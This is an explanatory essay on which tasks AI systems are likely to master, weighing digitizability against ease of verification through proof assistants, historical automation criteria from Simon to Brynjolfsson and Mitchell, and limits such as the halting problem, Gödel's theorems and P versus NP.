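# Which Tasks AI Systems Will Master, and Whether Being Digitizable Is Enough

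## What does it mean for a task to be digitizable, and for AI to master it?

A task is digitizable if a computer can store and process its inputs and outputs as discrete symbols, such as letters, numbers or the pixels of a photograph. Translating a document, playing chess, reading an X-ray and proving a theorem are all digitizable. Laying bricks is not, because its output is a physical wall.

One of the simplest predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it will master any digitizable task, meaning any task that people can put into symbols. The idea is appealing because AI systems are computer programs, which work on symbols, and two of the fields where AI has come furthest, programming and mathematics, consist almost entirely of symbols. Other forecasters think that ease of checking matters more, and that AI will master tasks whose results a machine can easily mark right or wrong.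 Mathematics is a good place to compare the two ideas because mathematicians can write it in a fully formal language and because AI has produced results there so quickly. The logician Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, called the recent advances in theorem proving by language models "astounding".

Testing either idea takes some care over words, because people who call a task "digital" may have any of three properties in mind.

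### Recording, stating and checking

The definition above requires only a record. A task is *formally digitizable* if someone can also state the permitted steps and the condition for success exactly enough for a program to apply them. Chess qualifies because its rules specify which moves are legal and what counts as checkmate. The remaining property is the task's checker, which determines whether an attempt succeeded. A checker can be a program, an experiment or a person. For AI, it matters a good deal whether a program can check attempts quickly and at almost no cost.

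A task can have some of these properties and lack others. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the example of a function that outputs 1 for any picture of a cat and 0 for any picture of a dog. A computer can store the pictures and the answers. Nobody can write down how the lines and colours distinguish cats from dogs, but anyone can now train a program to tell them apart. The task is therefore digitizable but not formally digitizable, and it is easy to check if someone has labelled the pictures. Finding the best move in chess is formally digitizable, because the rules give "best move" an exact meaning, but it is hard to check, because in most positions confirming the answer would mean working through more continuations than any computer can handle.

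A task can be easy to check even if it isn't done on a computer. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei mentions designing a car for the fastest quarter-mile and finding a catalyst that speeds up a chemical reaction. Both tasks are physical, but instruments can score the results if people build those instruments to work fast and at scale.

| Task | Can a computer record the inputs and outputs? | Can anyone state the rules and goal exactly? | Can a program check an attempt cheaply? |
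|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes, in a formal language | Yes for a formal proof; a proof in prose needs expert readers |
| Translating a language with few written texts | Yes | No | Hardly, with few reference translations to compare |
| Judging an essay | Yes | Only in part | Only against marks that people have already given |
| Cutting hair | Pictures and instructions, but not the haircut | No | No; the customer looks in a mirror |

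The translation example comes from a talk by Wei, an AI researcher at Meta, formerly at OpenAI. According to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, he contrasted AI's superhuman performance in competition mathematics with its trouble translating Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. This is a remark from a talk, not a measurement, but if it is right, digitizability alone cannot explain the difference, because both tasks take in text and produce text. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, an unofficial summary of the talk, lists both rarely written languages and hairdressing among the slow cases. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier, meaning that AI does some tasks very well and others badly even though people find them about equally hard.

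Wei notes that checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. But when the task is to judge an essay, the output is a mark, which a program can instantly compare with a teacher's mark. This comparison measures agreement with that teacher. Another teacher might have given a different mark, and there is no answer key to show which mark is right.

Haircuts are partly digitizable. A camera can record the customer's head as data, and a robot's motors take numerical commands. But the hair still has to be physically cut, and after a failed attempt it takes months to grow back.

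### What a proof assistant does

The word "digitize" is especially confusing in mathematics. Mathematicians have typed their papers on computers for decades, so in the ordinary sense mathematics is already digital. Johndrow's *From Proof to Program* quotes Avigad using the word in a much stronger sense. When he says that proof assistants support "the digitization of mathematics", he means translating it into a language that a computer can check line by line. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) likewise uses "digitalization" as another word for formalization. The fact that papers are typed therefore doesn't show that mathematics is digitized in this stronger sense, and much of it has not been formalized. At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "an awful lot of mathematics" was missing from the formal libraries (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings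 together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026).

Checking a proof requires no insight, so a computer can do it. This follows from a definition that Nesterov credits to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a finite sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, the last of which is the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from earlier ones, which means that some Aⱼ and the implication "Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ" have both already appeared.

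Writing out every step of a proof from the axioms is tedious. Buzzard, in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, estimates that expanding (x + y)² this way takes about 20 lines. A proof assistant such as Lean therefore lets its user give larger instructions, called tactics, and translates them into elementary steps. A core program, the kernel, checks those steps and is small enough for a sceptic to read its code.

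A chapter of an online Lean textbook, *Basics*, begins with a proof much like this one, here with different letters:

```
example (x y z : ℝ) : x * y * z = y * (x * z) := by
  rw [mul_comm x y]
  rw [mul_assoc y x z]
```

The top line states the theorem that, for real numbers x, y and z, the product on the left equals the product on the right. Lean treats that equation as the goal. The next two lines are the proof. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of a known identity with the other wherever that side appears in the goal.

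- `mul_comm x y` is the identity x·y = y·x. Lean reads x·y·z as (x·y)·z, so the rewrite turns the left side into (y·x)·z.
- `mul_assoc y x z` is the identity (y·x)·z = y·(x·z). After this rewrite the goal is y·(x·z) = y·(x·z).

Both sides now match. According to course notes from Imperial College London, `rw` finishes by checking whether the goal has become a plain identity like this, so the proof is complete. If the user deleted the last line, Lean would report an unproved goal.

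This task has all three properties, but the second is limited because Lean certifies the formal statement without checking that it expresses what the mathematician meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) illustrates the danger with Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If a formal version starts them at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and an AI system could produce a correct, certified proof that seems to refute the theorem. Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told the Stanford symposium that checking definitions and statements against their intent would remain a human activity. Formalizing is also slow. Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026 that it typically took five to ten times as long as writing the original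 proof, though AI tools were beginning to automate it.

### How current models learn

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Pretraining* gives those numbers their first useful values. Developers feed the model existing text, the model computes a probability for each word or fragment that might come next, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After enough text, the model can plausibly continue a French sentence, a recipe or a proof, without anyone having to write down the rules of French. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes machine learning in general as a way to get computers to perform tasks without explicit instructions, often by generalizing from patterns in data.

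In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces attempts, a checker scores each one, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the checker is automatic and gives a definite verdict, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wei points out that imitation has to come first, because a model that never succeeds leaves the algorithm nothing to reinforce. After that, he argues, the model gains more from its own attempts than from copying people, whose strengths differ from its own.

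Pretraining needs records, and reinforcement learning needs a score. Neither needs an exact statement of the rules, so programs could learn to tell cats from dogs without one. Exact rules help indirectly, because they often let someone write a program that checks the answers.

Pretraining also needs large numbers of existing records. Tlingit is as digitizable as English, but there is far less of it to learn from. Formal mathematics has had a similar problem. *AI for Mathematics* reported in January 2026 that language models reasoned less well in formal languages than in ordinary prose, and attributed the gap to a severe scarcity of formal data.

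### Mastery, and the difference between a task and a job

Mastery here means reliably performing at least as well as skilled humans over the whole range of a task, so a good score on one selected test is not enough. Klowden and Tao describe systems that beat human experts on complex mathematical problems but also make blunders such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime, a combination that would be surprising in a human mathematician.

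The second batch of First Proof, a project that sets AI systems research problems whose solutions have never appeared online, illustrates the gap between an impressive result and mastery. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that models publicly available in late May 2026 produced at least one solution that expert referees accepted for seven of the ten problems. That count includes every problem solved by any of four systems, so no single system solved more than seven, and some may have solved fewer. First Proof ran under controlled conditions, but Tao warns that much of the other public evidence does not show how many attempts a success took, because developers announce successes and not failures, and reliability cannot be judged without that number.

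The "whole range" part of the definition is harder to test because benchmarks seldom include rare cases. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle such cases, but will often have to learn inside real organizations doing real work.

A task has an input, an output and some standard of success. A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI can master one of those tasks without eliminating the job. Physics World reported in 2025 that computers were already taking over many tasks that mathematicians used to do. Tao describes solving problems as one part of a mathematician's work, alongside building theories, teaching, mentoring and serving the research community. The claim about digitizability concerns tasks, so whether mathematicians keep their jobs would neither confirm nor refute it.

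Almost any job has some small digital part, so a defender of the claim can cheat by pointing to that part. For example, choosing a hairstyle from a photograph is digitizable, but success at it should not count as progress in cutting hair.

### Three strengths of the claim

Tao observes that predictions about AI in mathematics are really templates: *some* tools, at *some* expense, will do *some* tasks with *some* success rate, and each way of filling in the blanks gives a different conjecture. "AI will master digitizable tasks" has a blank of its own, in the word "will". It could mean any of these:

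1. **In principle.** For every digitizable task, there could be a program that masters it.
2. **Eventually.** For every digitizable task, AI will in fact master it, given time.
3. **First.** AI will master digitizable tasks before it masters other tasks.

The in-principle and eventual versions make digitizability a *sufficient condition*, a property that guarantees the outcome. A *necessary condition* is one without which the outcome cannot occur. A wood fire needs oxygen, but oxygen alone doesn't start one. Similarly, digitizability could be one of several things that together produce mastery without guaranteeing it on its own.

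The distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions determines what counts as evidence. If even one digitizable task stays unmastered, being digitizable is not sufficient for mastery. A robot's failure to cut hair is irrelevant to that claim, because cutting hair is not a digitizable task. Refuting the claim that being digitizable is *necessary* would require a task that AI has mastered even though its inputs and outputs can't be recorded.

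The phrase "stays unmastered" is awkward because it sets no deadline. The in-principle version specifies no cost or date, so only an argument that no program could do the task would refute it. That argument would also refute the eventual version, since AI cannot master a task that no program could do. But a task that AI does badly in October 2026 refutes neither version. A defender of the eventual version can always reply that it is still early, so experience can count against that version only if it has a deadline.

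Wei has proposed a similar claim based on ease of verification instead of digitizability. His "verifier's rule" is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Unlike the bare claim about digitizability, this rule excludes impossible tasks. He expects AI to succeed within the next few years on solvable problems whose solutions people can agree on, check in seconds, check in large numbers, score with little noise and rank by quality.

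The "first" version says that AI will master digitizable tasks before other tasks, which can be true even if it never masters some of them. As a tendency, this seems quite plausible. Wei says that progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one, because developers can iterate faster there. One slow case, such as Tlingit translation, would not disprove a tendency. But this version does not rank digitizable tasks against each other, so it does not help a forecaster decide whether AI will master proving theorems, translating or marking essays first.

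A long list of digital tasks that AI has mastered would not show that being digitizable is enough. Wei notes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have been quick and easy to check. Most of them were also digital, so AI's success on them supports about equally the idea that AI masters tasks that are digitizable and the idea that it masters tasks that are easy to check. The cases that could separate these ideas are digital tasks that are hard to check and physical tasks that are easy to check, such as those scored with a stopwatch.

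## How well did earlier criteria predict which tasks machines would take over?

Since the 1950s, researchers have proposed rules for what machines will be able to do, so we now have a record to judge them by. Some researchers expected too much too soon, and others ruled out tasks that machines took over within a few years.

### Newell and Simon's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it.

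Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if someone can state it explicitly and in numbers, and solve it by known and feasible methods of computation. They called all other problems ill-structured. For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers, and nobody has an exact measure of how good a school system is. They also said that no algorithm is available for most practical problems.

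People solve such problems anyway, and Simon and Newell thought they were beginning to understand how. People use heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one, and a programmer can write heuristics into a computer. Simon and Newell's main evidence was a program, built with J. C. Shaw, that searched for proofs of mathematical theorems. They stressed that it discovered proofs and did not just verify them, since a simple algorithm could verify them.

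From this they concluded that machines would, in the "visible future", handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. They also gave dates. Within ten years, they predicted:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
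- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the fuller wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The chess prediction is the easiest to assess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Conversable Economist notes that this took vastly more powerful computers. The theorem and music predictions are harder to assess because the result depends on which theorems count as important and which critics are asked about the music. In 1957, Simon could already cite a "competent judge" who found a computer's counterpoint interesting. The psychology prediction concerns how psychologists write their theories, so it has little bearing on what machines can do.

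In a 1998 email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible if only the outcomes matter, but a forecast of ten years for something that takes forty is not much use for planning.

The reasoning behind the predictions had another weakness: it ruled out no mental task. Simon (1973) later argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think AI needs new kinds of problem-solving process for the ill-structured ones. If he was right, machines could eventually take over every mental task, but his argument doesn't show which they would take over first. In the terms of the previous section, Simon and Newell applied the "eventual" version of the claim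 to all mental tasks and added a deadline, which proved wrong.

### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane later proposed a rule that excluded some tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they argued that computers replace people in *routine* tasks, meaning those a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. They expected computers to help workers, not replace them, in nonroutine tasks such as solving unfamiliar problems or managing people.

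One earlier criterion was based on what a computer does, which is to process symbols by following stored instructions that specify exactly what to do in each situation. An early example of a machine following stored instructions is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. If a programmer has to write down every step, a computer can do only what somebody can describe step by step.

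Much of what people do fails that test. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can recognize a friend's face but can't list the measurements and comparisons that would let a stranger pick it out. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named this Polanyi's paradox and argued that engineers cannot program a process that nobody explicitly understands. His examples were breaking an egg over a mixing bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

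"Routine" is a stricter condition than "formally digitizable", because a routine task also needs a known procedure for reaching the goal. Chess has exact rules, but no grandmaster can write out everything that goes into choosing a good move.

The rule fit the period it was built to explain well. Autor and colleagues combined a US government dictionary of what each occupation involves with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They found that from the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more nonroutine analytic and interactive work. The shift was concentrated in industries that adopted computers quickly, and appeared at every level of education. Autor later reported that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, many of them heavy in routine tasks, fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012.

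These figures support the rule's claim that computers take over routine work. They hardly test its claim that computers can't do nonroutine work, because programs that learn from examples played little part in the economy of those decades. Autor and colleagues knew this, and wrote that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". They mentioned neural networks, the learning programs that later became the basis of modern AI, as still under development.

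### Susskind's objection

The other half of the rule, that nonroutine tasks would be hard to automate, soon proved wrong for some tasks. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) lists tasks that economists had called nonroutine and that machines then began to do. The 2003 paper had classed driving through city traffic, reading the handwriting on a cheque and medical diagnosis as nonroutine. Autor again used the example of identifying a bird in 2015, and an app that could do this came out later that year.

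Some of Susskind's cases are stronger than others. His evidence on driving was that an early type of driverless car had appeared in 2005 and that almost all the major car companies were developing driverless cars when he wrote, which is a long way from mastery. He also cites American restaurants that installed 100,000 tablets so that customers could order and pay without a waiter, but this changed the task by giving part of it to the customer, and somebody still has to carry the food. Handwriting and diagnosis are better examples. One program, drawing on 129,450 past cases, matched dermatologists' accuracy in predicting whether a photographed patch of skin was cancerous.

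Autor argued that machines could do tasks for which nobody could write the rules because programs now infer our unspoken rules from examples. On this view, the routine-task rule still holds, and some tasks were more routine than they looked. Susskind thinks this explanation is incomplete, because a machine may follow rules that no human follows. Deep Blue, for example, examined about 200 million possibilities a second when it played Kasparov, far more than any human could. Susskind argues that the routine-task rule failed because it rested on the assumption that one must understand and copy how a person does a task before automating it.

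Skin cancer diagnosis helps decide between these explanations. A program trained only on doctors' diagnoses may be recovering what doctors know but can't say. But Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, point out that developers can instead train programs on the results of later biopsies, and that these programs can be more accurate than doctors. Programs that are more accurate than doctors can't merely be copying them. This favours Susskind, although he concedes that it is hard to work out what rules the newest machines follow, and so how far those rules resemble ours.

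His objection is a little less damaging to the 2003 paper than it sounds. Autor and colleagues had said in a footnote that it is a fallacy to assume a computer must reproduce everything a person does. Cash machines had taken over much of the work of bank tellers without being able to verify a signature or make conversation. But Autor and colleagues had not allowed for a program whose rules nobody had written.

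Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable", which describes a task that a machine can do by following rules someone has written, whether or not people do it that way. This criterion is more accurate but predicts much less, because judging whether a task is routinisable requires already knowing whether a machine could do it. He adds that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time, but he doesn't give a way to tell which tasks will join it next.

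### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed a different pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard, such as playing checkers or doing intelligence tests, are often easy for computers, while things a one-year-old does without effort, such as seeing and moving around, are very hard for them.

Moravec's *The Universal Robot* describes how groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

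Moravec's explanation, in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), is that human calculation depends on much older and more complicated mental machinery. He compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People have to concentrate hard to keep the pool still enough for the ripples to show, whereas a computer can calculate without the older machinery. Autor thinks Polanyi's paradox explains the same facts. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit tools, so the rules are already written down, but the abilities to see and to grasp objects evolved, so somebody would have to reverse-engineer them.

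On this view, machines will take over office work before housework. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec wrote that even if computers soon automated most of our informational needs, people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport. This ordering has held up fairly well, and it fits Wei's observation that AI has progressed much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

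Moravec's prediction held up badly for perception. He had classed both seeing and handling objects as hard for machines, but on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the error rate of recognition programs fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 3 percent in 2017, according to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, who put the human rate at about 5 percent. Robots remained clumsy over the same years. A camera can turn a scene into data, and people can label millions of pictures cheaply, but there is no equally cheap way to collect millions of attempts at picking things up. So digital form seems to have mattered here, together with the supply of labelled examples.

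### Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's eight criteria

By 2017, learning from examples had clearly changed which tasks machines could do. Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Mitchell, a computer scientist, tried to identify what made a task suitable for this kind of learning. Their article gives eight criteria, and its supplement has a more detailed list of 21 items.

The article also applies the list to occupations such as law. It concludes that a machine could learn to help sort documents that might be relevant to a case, but would have a much harder time interviewing witnesses or developing a winning strategy. It doesn't score these tasks item by item, so the last two columns below give plausible answers for two of them.

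| Criterion | Does it call for digital form? | Sorting documents | Developing a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Indirectly, since a program needs both as data | Yes: a document goes in, "relevant" or "not relevant" comes out | No: a strategy has no fixed form |
| 2. Large digital data sets of inputs and outputs exist, or people can create them | Yes, explicitly | Yes: lawyers can label thousands of files | Hardly: each case adds one example |
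| 3. Feedback is clear, with definable goals and metrics | No | Yes: compare with the lawyers' labels | In part: a win is clear, but it comes late and has many causes |
| 4. No long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense | No | Mostly | No |
| 5. No need to explain the decision in detail | No | Mostly | No: the client will want reasons |
| 6. Some tolerance for error | No | Yes, if lawyers review the selection | Little |
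| 7. The task does not change quickly | No | Yes, within one case | In part: laws and opponents change |
| 8. No special dexterity, physical skill or mobility | Indirectly, since it rules out most physical work | Yes | Yes |

Only the second criterion mentions digital data. Digital tasks are more likely to meet the first and eighth, and the other five have nothing to do with digital form. Both of the lawyer's tasks in the table take in text and produce text, so both are digitizable. They differ in how many examples there are, how soon anyone learns whether an answer was right and how much reasoning the answer takes. A witness interview can also be digitized by recording the questions and answers, but nobody can check the lawyer's choice of next question against a known right answer.

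*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) expanded the list to 23 statements and used it to score 18,156 tasks in 964 American occupations. People hired online rated each kind of work activity on every statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78 out of 5, and concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9. Most occupations had some tasks that suited machine learning, but few if any had only such tasks.

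These scores are raters' opinions about tasks, and nobody checked them by running a machine on the tasks. Some look odd. Morticians and funeral directors scored 3.89, almost the top, though part of their work is plainly physical. Public address announcers, whose output is speech, scored among the lowest. The scores are also averages of ratings, so a task that fails one condition can still score well if it rates highly on others. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure general suitability, but it can't identify a condition that a task must meet. The indices of AI exposure that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 use newer methods.

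The fourth criterion, about long chains of reasoning, has held up worst. It was based partly on a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Research mathematics takes far more than a second of thought and draws on a wide knowledge of earlier work, yet AI systems have since solved most of the problems in First Proof's second batch. This is probably partly because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a model much of the background knowledge that programs lacked in 2017.

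The sixth criterion also needs an exception. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought machine learning suited tasks that tolerate errors and do not require provably correct answers, because learned programs always make some mistakes. This holds for a program working alone. But if a reliable proof assistant checks every attempt, the program can fail a hundred times and still produce a correct proof.

They did limit the criteria to the methods dominant at the time, which mostly learned from labelled examples. They also made an exception for Go and chess, because a computer can simulate those games perfectly and so generate millions of examples itself. In a passage on creative work, they came close to a better rule. They noted that software could already design unusual and effective heat exchangers, and said this approach works well when people can specify the goal and a program can evaluate the solutions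 automatically. Wei and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later made that condition central to their forecasts.

### Where digital form fits in

Most of these criteria include digital form, but none makes it sufficient. Autor and colleagues described computers as processors of symbols, but added that someone must be able to write the rules for the task. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell listed digital data as one of eight criteria. Simon and Newell made the broader claim that machines would handle all mental problems, however badly structured.

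The 2003 rule did not treat digital form as necessary either. One of its examples of a routine task is the physical job of moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Machines could do this because the factory keeps everything in the same position. The same machines might be useless in a repair shop. Simon had made the general point in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility.

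Digital form also could not have predicted the dates, because a task usually has the same inputs and outputs before and after machines learn to do it. Chess was as digital in 1957 as in 1997. In 2003, Autor and colleagues listed reading a handwritten cheque as beyond the reach of programmable rules. Banks could scan cheques at the time, and the cheques were no more digital when machines learned to read them. What changed was the computing power, the number of examples and the methods of learning.

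## Are there precisely stated digital tasks that no machine can master?

Some digital tasks can be stated exactly, yet no program can do them correctly in every case. Logicians proved this in the 1930s. Other tasks are possible in theory but would take longer than the age of the universe, and still others come with too little information to determine the answer. If mastery means getting every case right, these tasks refute the claim that some program could in principle master any given digitizable task. They matter much less if the standard is what skilled people can do.

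### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of reading any program, together with its input, and deciding whether the program will eventually stop. For example, a program that counts down from ten stops, but one that counts up until it reaches the largest whole number never does, because there is no such number. The task is formally digitizable because the input is text, the answer is yes or no, and the rules of the programming language determine which answer is correct.

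To see why no program can do this in every case, suppose that someone had written one, called `halts`, that always gave the right answer in a finite time. Anyone could then use it to build another program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Given the text of a program p, `contrary` uses `halts` to predict whether p would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no program can correctly predict whether every program will stop on every input.

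This proof does not depend on how `halts` works, so it applies to a trained language model as much as to hand-written rules, and a faster computer would not help. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives a similar argument about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. It then shows that no machine can tell for every other machine whether it will ever print a given symbol. Rice's later theorem rules out a perfect program for any non-trivial question about how programs behave, including whether they work correctly.

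The proof allows considerable partial success, since many programs are easy to judge. Turing wrote that, as far as anyone then knew, it might be possible to work out any given number of the answers, though not by one uniform method. After enough answers had been worked out, getting more would require "an essentially new method".

The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a program on it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and an observer could in theory wait to see which. But this would be hopeless in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

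### Searching for proofs

Many questions in mathematics can be restated as halting problems, such as whether an equation in x and y has integer solutions. A program can try every pair of integers and stop at the first solution. It would stop on x² + y² = 2, which is solved when x and y are each 1 or −1. On x² + y² = 3 it would run forever, though a person can see that there is no solution, because no two of the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on add up to 3.

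No fixed method can always find such a shortcut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* recounts that Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no general method can decide whether any given equation of this kind, built from addition and multiplication, has an integer solution.

The search for proofs is one-sided in the same way. Because a program can check any formal proof, it can also find every theorem by listing all possible texts in order of length and keeping those that pass the check. The search will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one, but it will never end for a statement that has none, and nobody can tell just by waiting whether a proof is still to come.

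Turing proved that no program can always remove this uncertainty. He showed how to write, for any given machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A program that could decide whether any given formula is provable could therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which he had already shown to be impossible.

It follows that no program can calculate, for every statement, an upper limit on how long a proof one would have to look for. Suppose a program could take any statement and return a number n such that, if the statement has a proof, it has one of at most n symbols. Another program could then check every text up to that length and determine whether the statement has a proof. But no program can do that for every statement. So for any computable limit, some provable statements have only longer proofs.

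The proofs that people and AI systems look for can already be very long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to produce a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A shorter proof may exist, but checking every possible text in turn would find neither in any practical amount of time. With 100 available symbols, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of just 20 characters, and checking them at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 300 trillion years.

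These results don't apply to all of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Alfred Tarski found a method that decides every statement in a standard formal version of Euclidean geometry. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is also decidable. Knowing that a field is formal therefore isn't enough to tell whether a program can decide every question in it.

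### What Gödel's theorems add

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems. By the first, in its modern form, every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and formal if a program can recognize its axioms and check each step of a proof. Searching such a system for a proof and a disproof side by side will therefore never settle some statements. By the second theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency.

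Gödel's incompleteness theorem is about what can be proved within a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is often misunderstood to mean that some truths can't be proved at all. Anyone can make an unprovable statement provable by adding it as an axiom, though this gives no reason to believe it. Ordinary mathematics offers better examples, such as Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero. It can't be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with stronger methods.

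Because of incompleteness, an AI system that proves theorems from a fixed set of axioms cannot settle every mathematical question, whichever axioms it uses. A human mathematician who accepts only the same axioms has the same limit.

### When checking is easy and finding is hard

A task can be possible in theory and still require too much computation to be practical. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that have such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.

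A standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each involving three variables, and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Checking a proposed solution only takes one reading of the list, but finding one by trial and error may require trying all 2ⁿ combinations for n variables, and each extra variable doubles that number.

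Secret keys show how large the gap can be. Suppose someone has an encrypted message and enough of its original text to recognize the right key at once. The key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and a computer tries 10¹⁸ keys a second:

- There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys.
- Trying them all takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 10¹³ years, or several hundred times the age of the universe.

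On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys, which is hardly better than having to try them all. The checker for this task is nearly perfect, but it only shows whether a guess is right, and a wrong guess doesn't help in choosing the next one. If these results are the only information available, no method on an ordinary computer can reliably beat guessing.

A real cipher has internal structure, though, and a cleverer method might exploit it. Whether every problem in NP can be solved efficiently is the open question of whether P equals NP. Computer scientists know of no general way to turn a fast method for checking solutions into a fast method for finding them, and most think none exists, but nobody has proved it.

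Whether P equals NP also matters for proofs. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem when n counts toward the input's size, because a program can check a proposed proof quickly. Limiting the length guarantees that the search ends, but it could still take too long to be practical. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, a computer could find any reasonably short proof that exists.

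AI systems have recently produced results about these limits. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an internal model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. The claimed method takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it would not show that P equals NP. Lean had checked the proof, but outside experts had not yet reviewed it.

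A result in the other direction came a month later. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n grid of numbers, needs more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Researchers had long regarded this as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes that the result does not settle whether P and NP differ, and reports finding no documented full review by mathematicians. Forecasts that treat today's best known method as a permanent limit are therefore risky.

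NP also classifies problems by their hardest cases. Delivery companies plan good routes every day without finding the best possible ones, and an AI system could do the same. Even approximation may have limits. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a claimed AI proof of the unique games conjecture. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as any problem in NP. That would still concern the worst cases, and everyday ones may be much easier.

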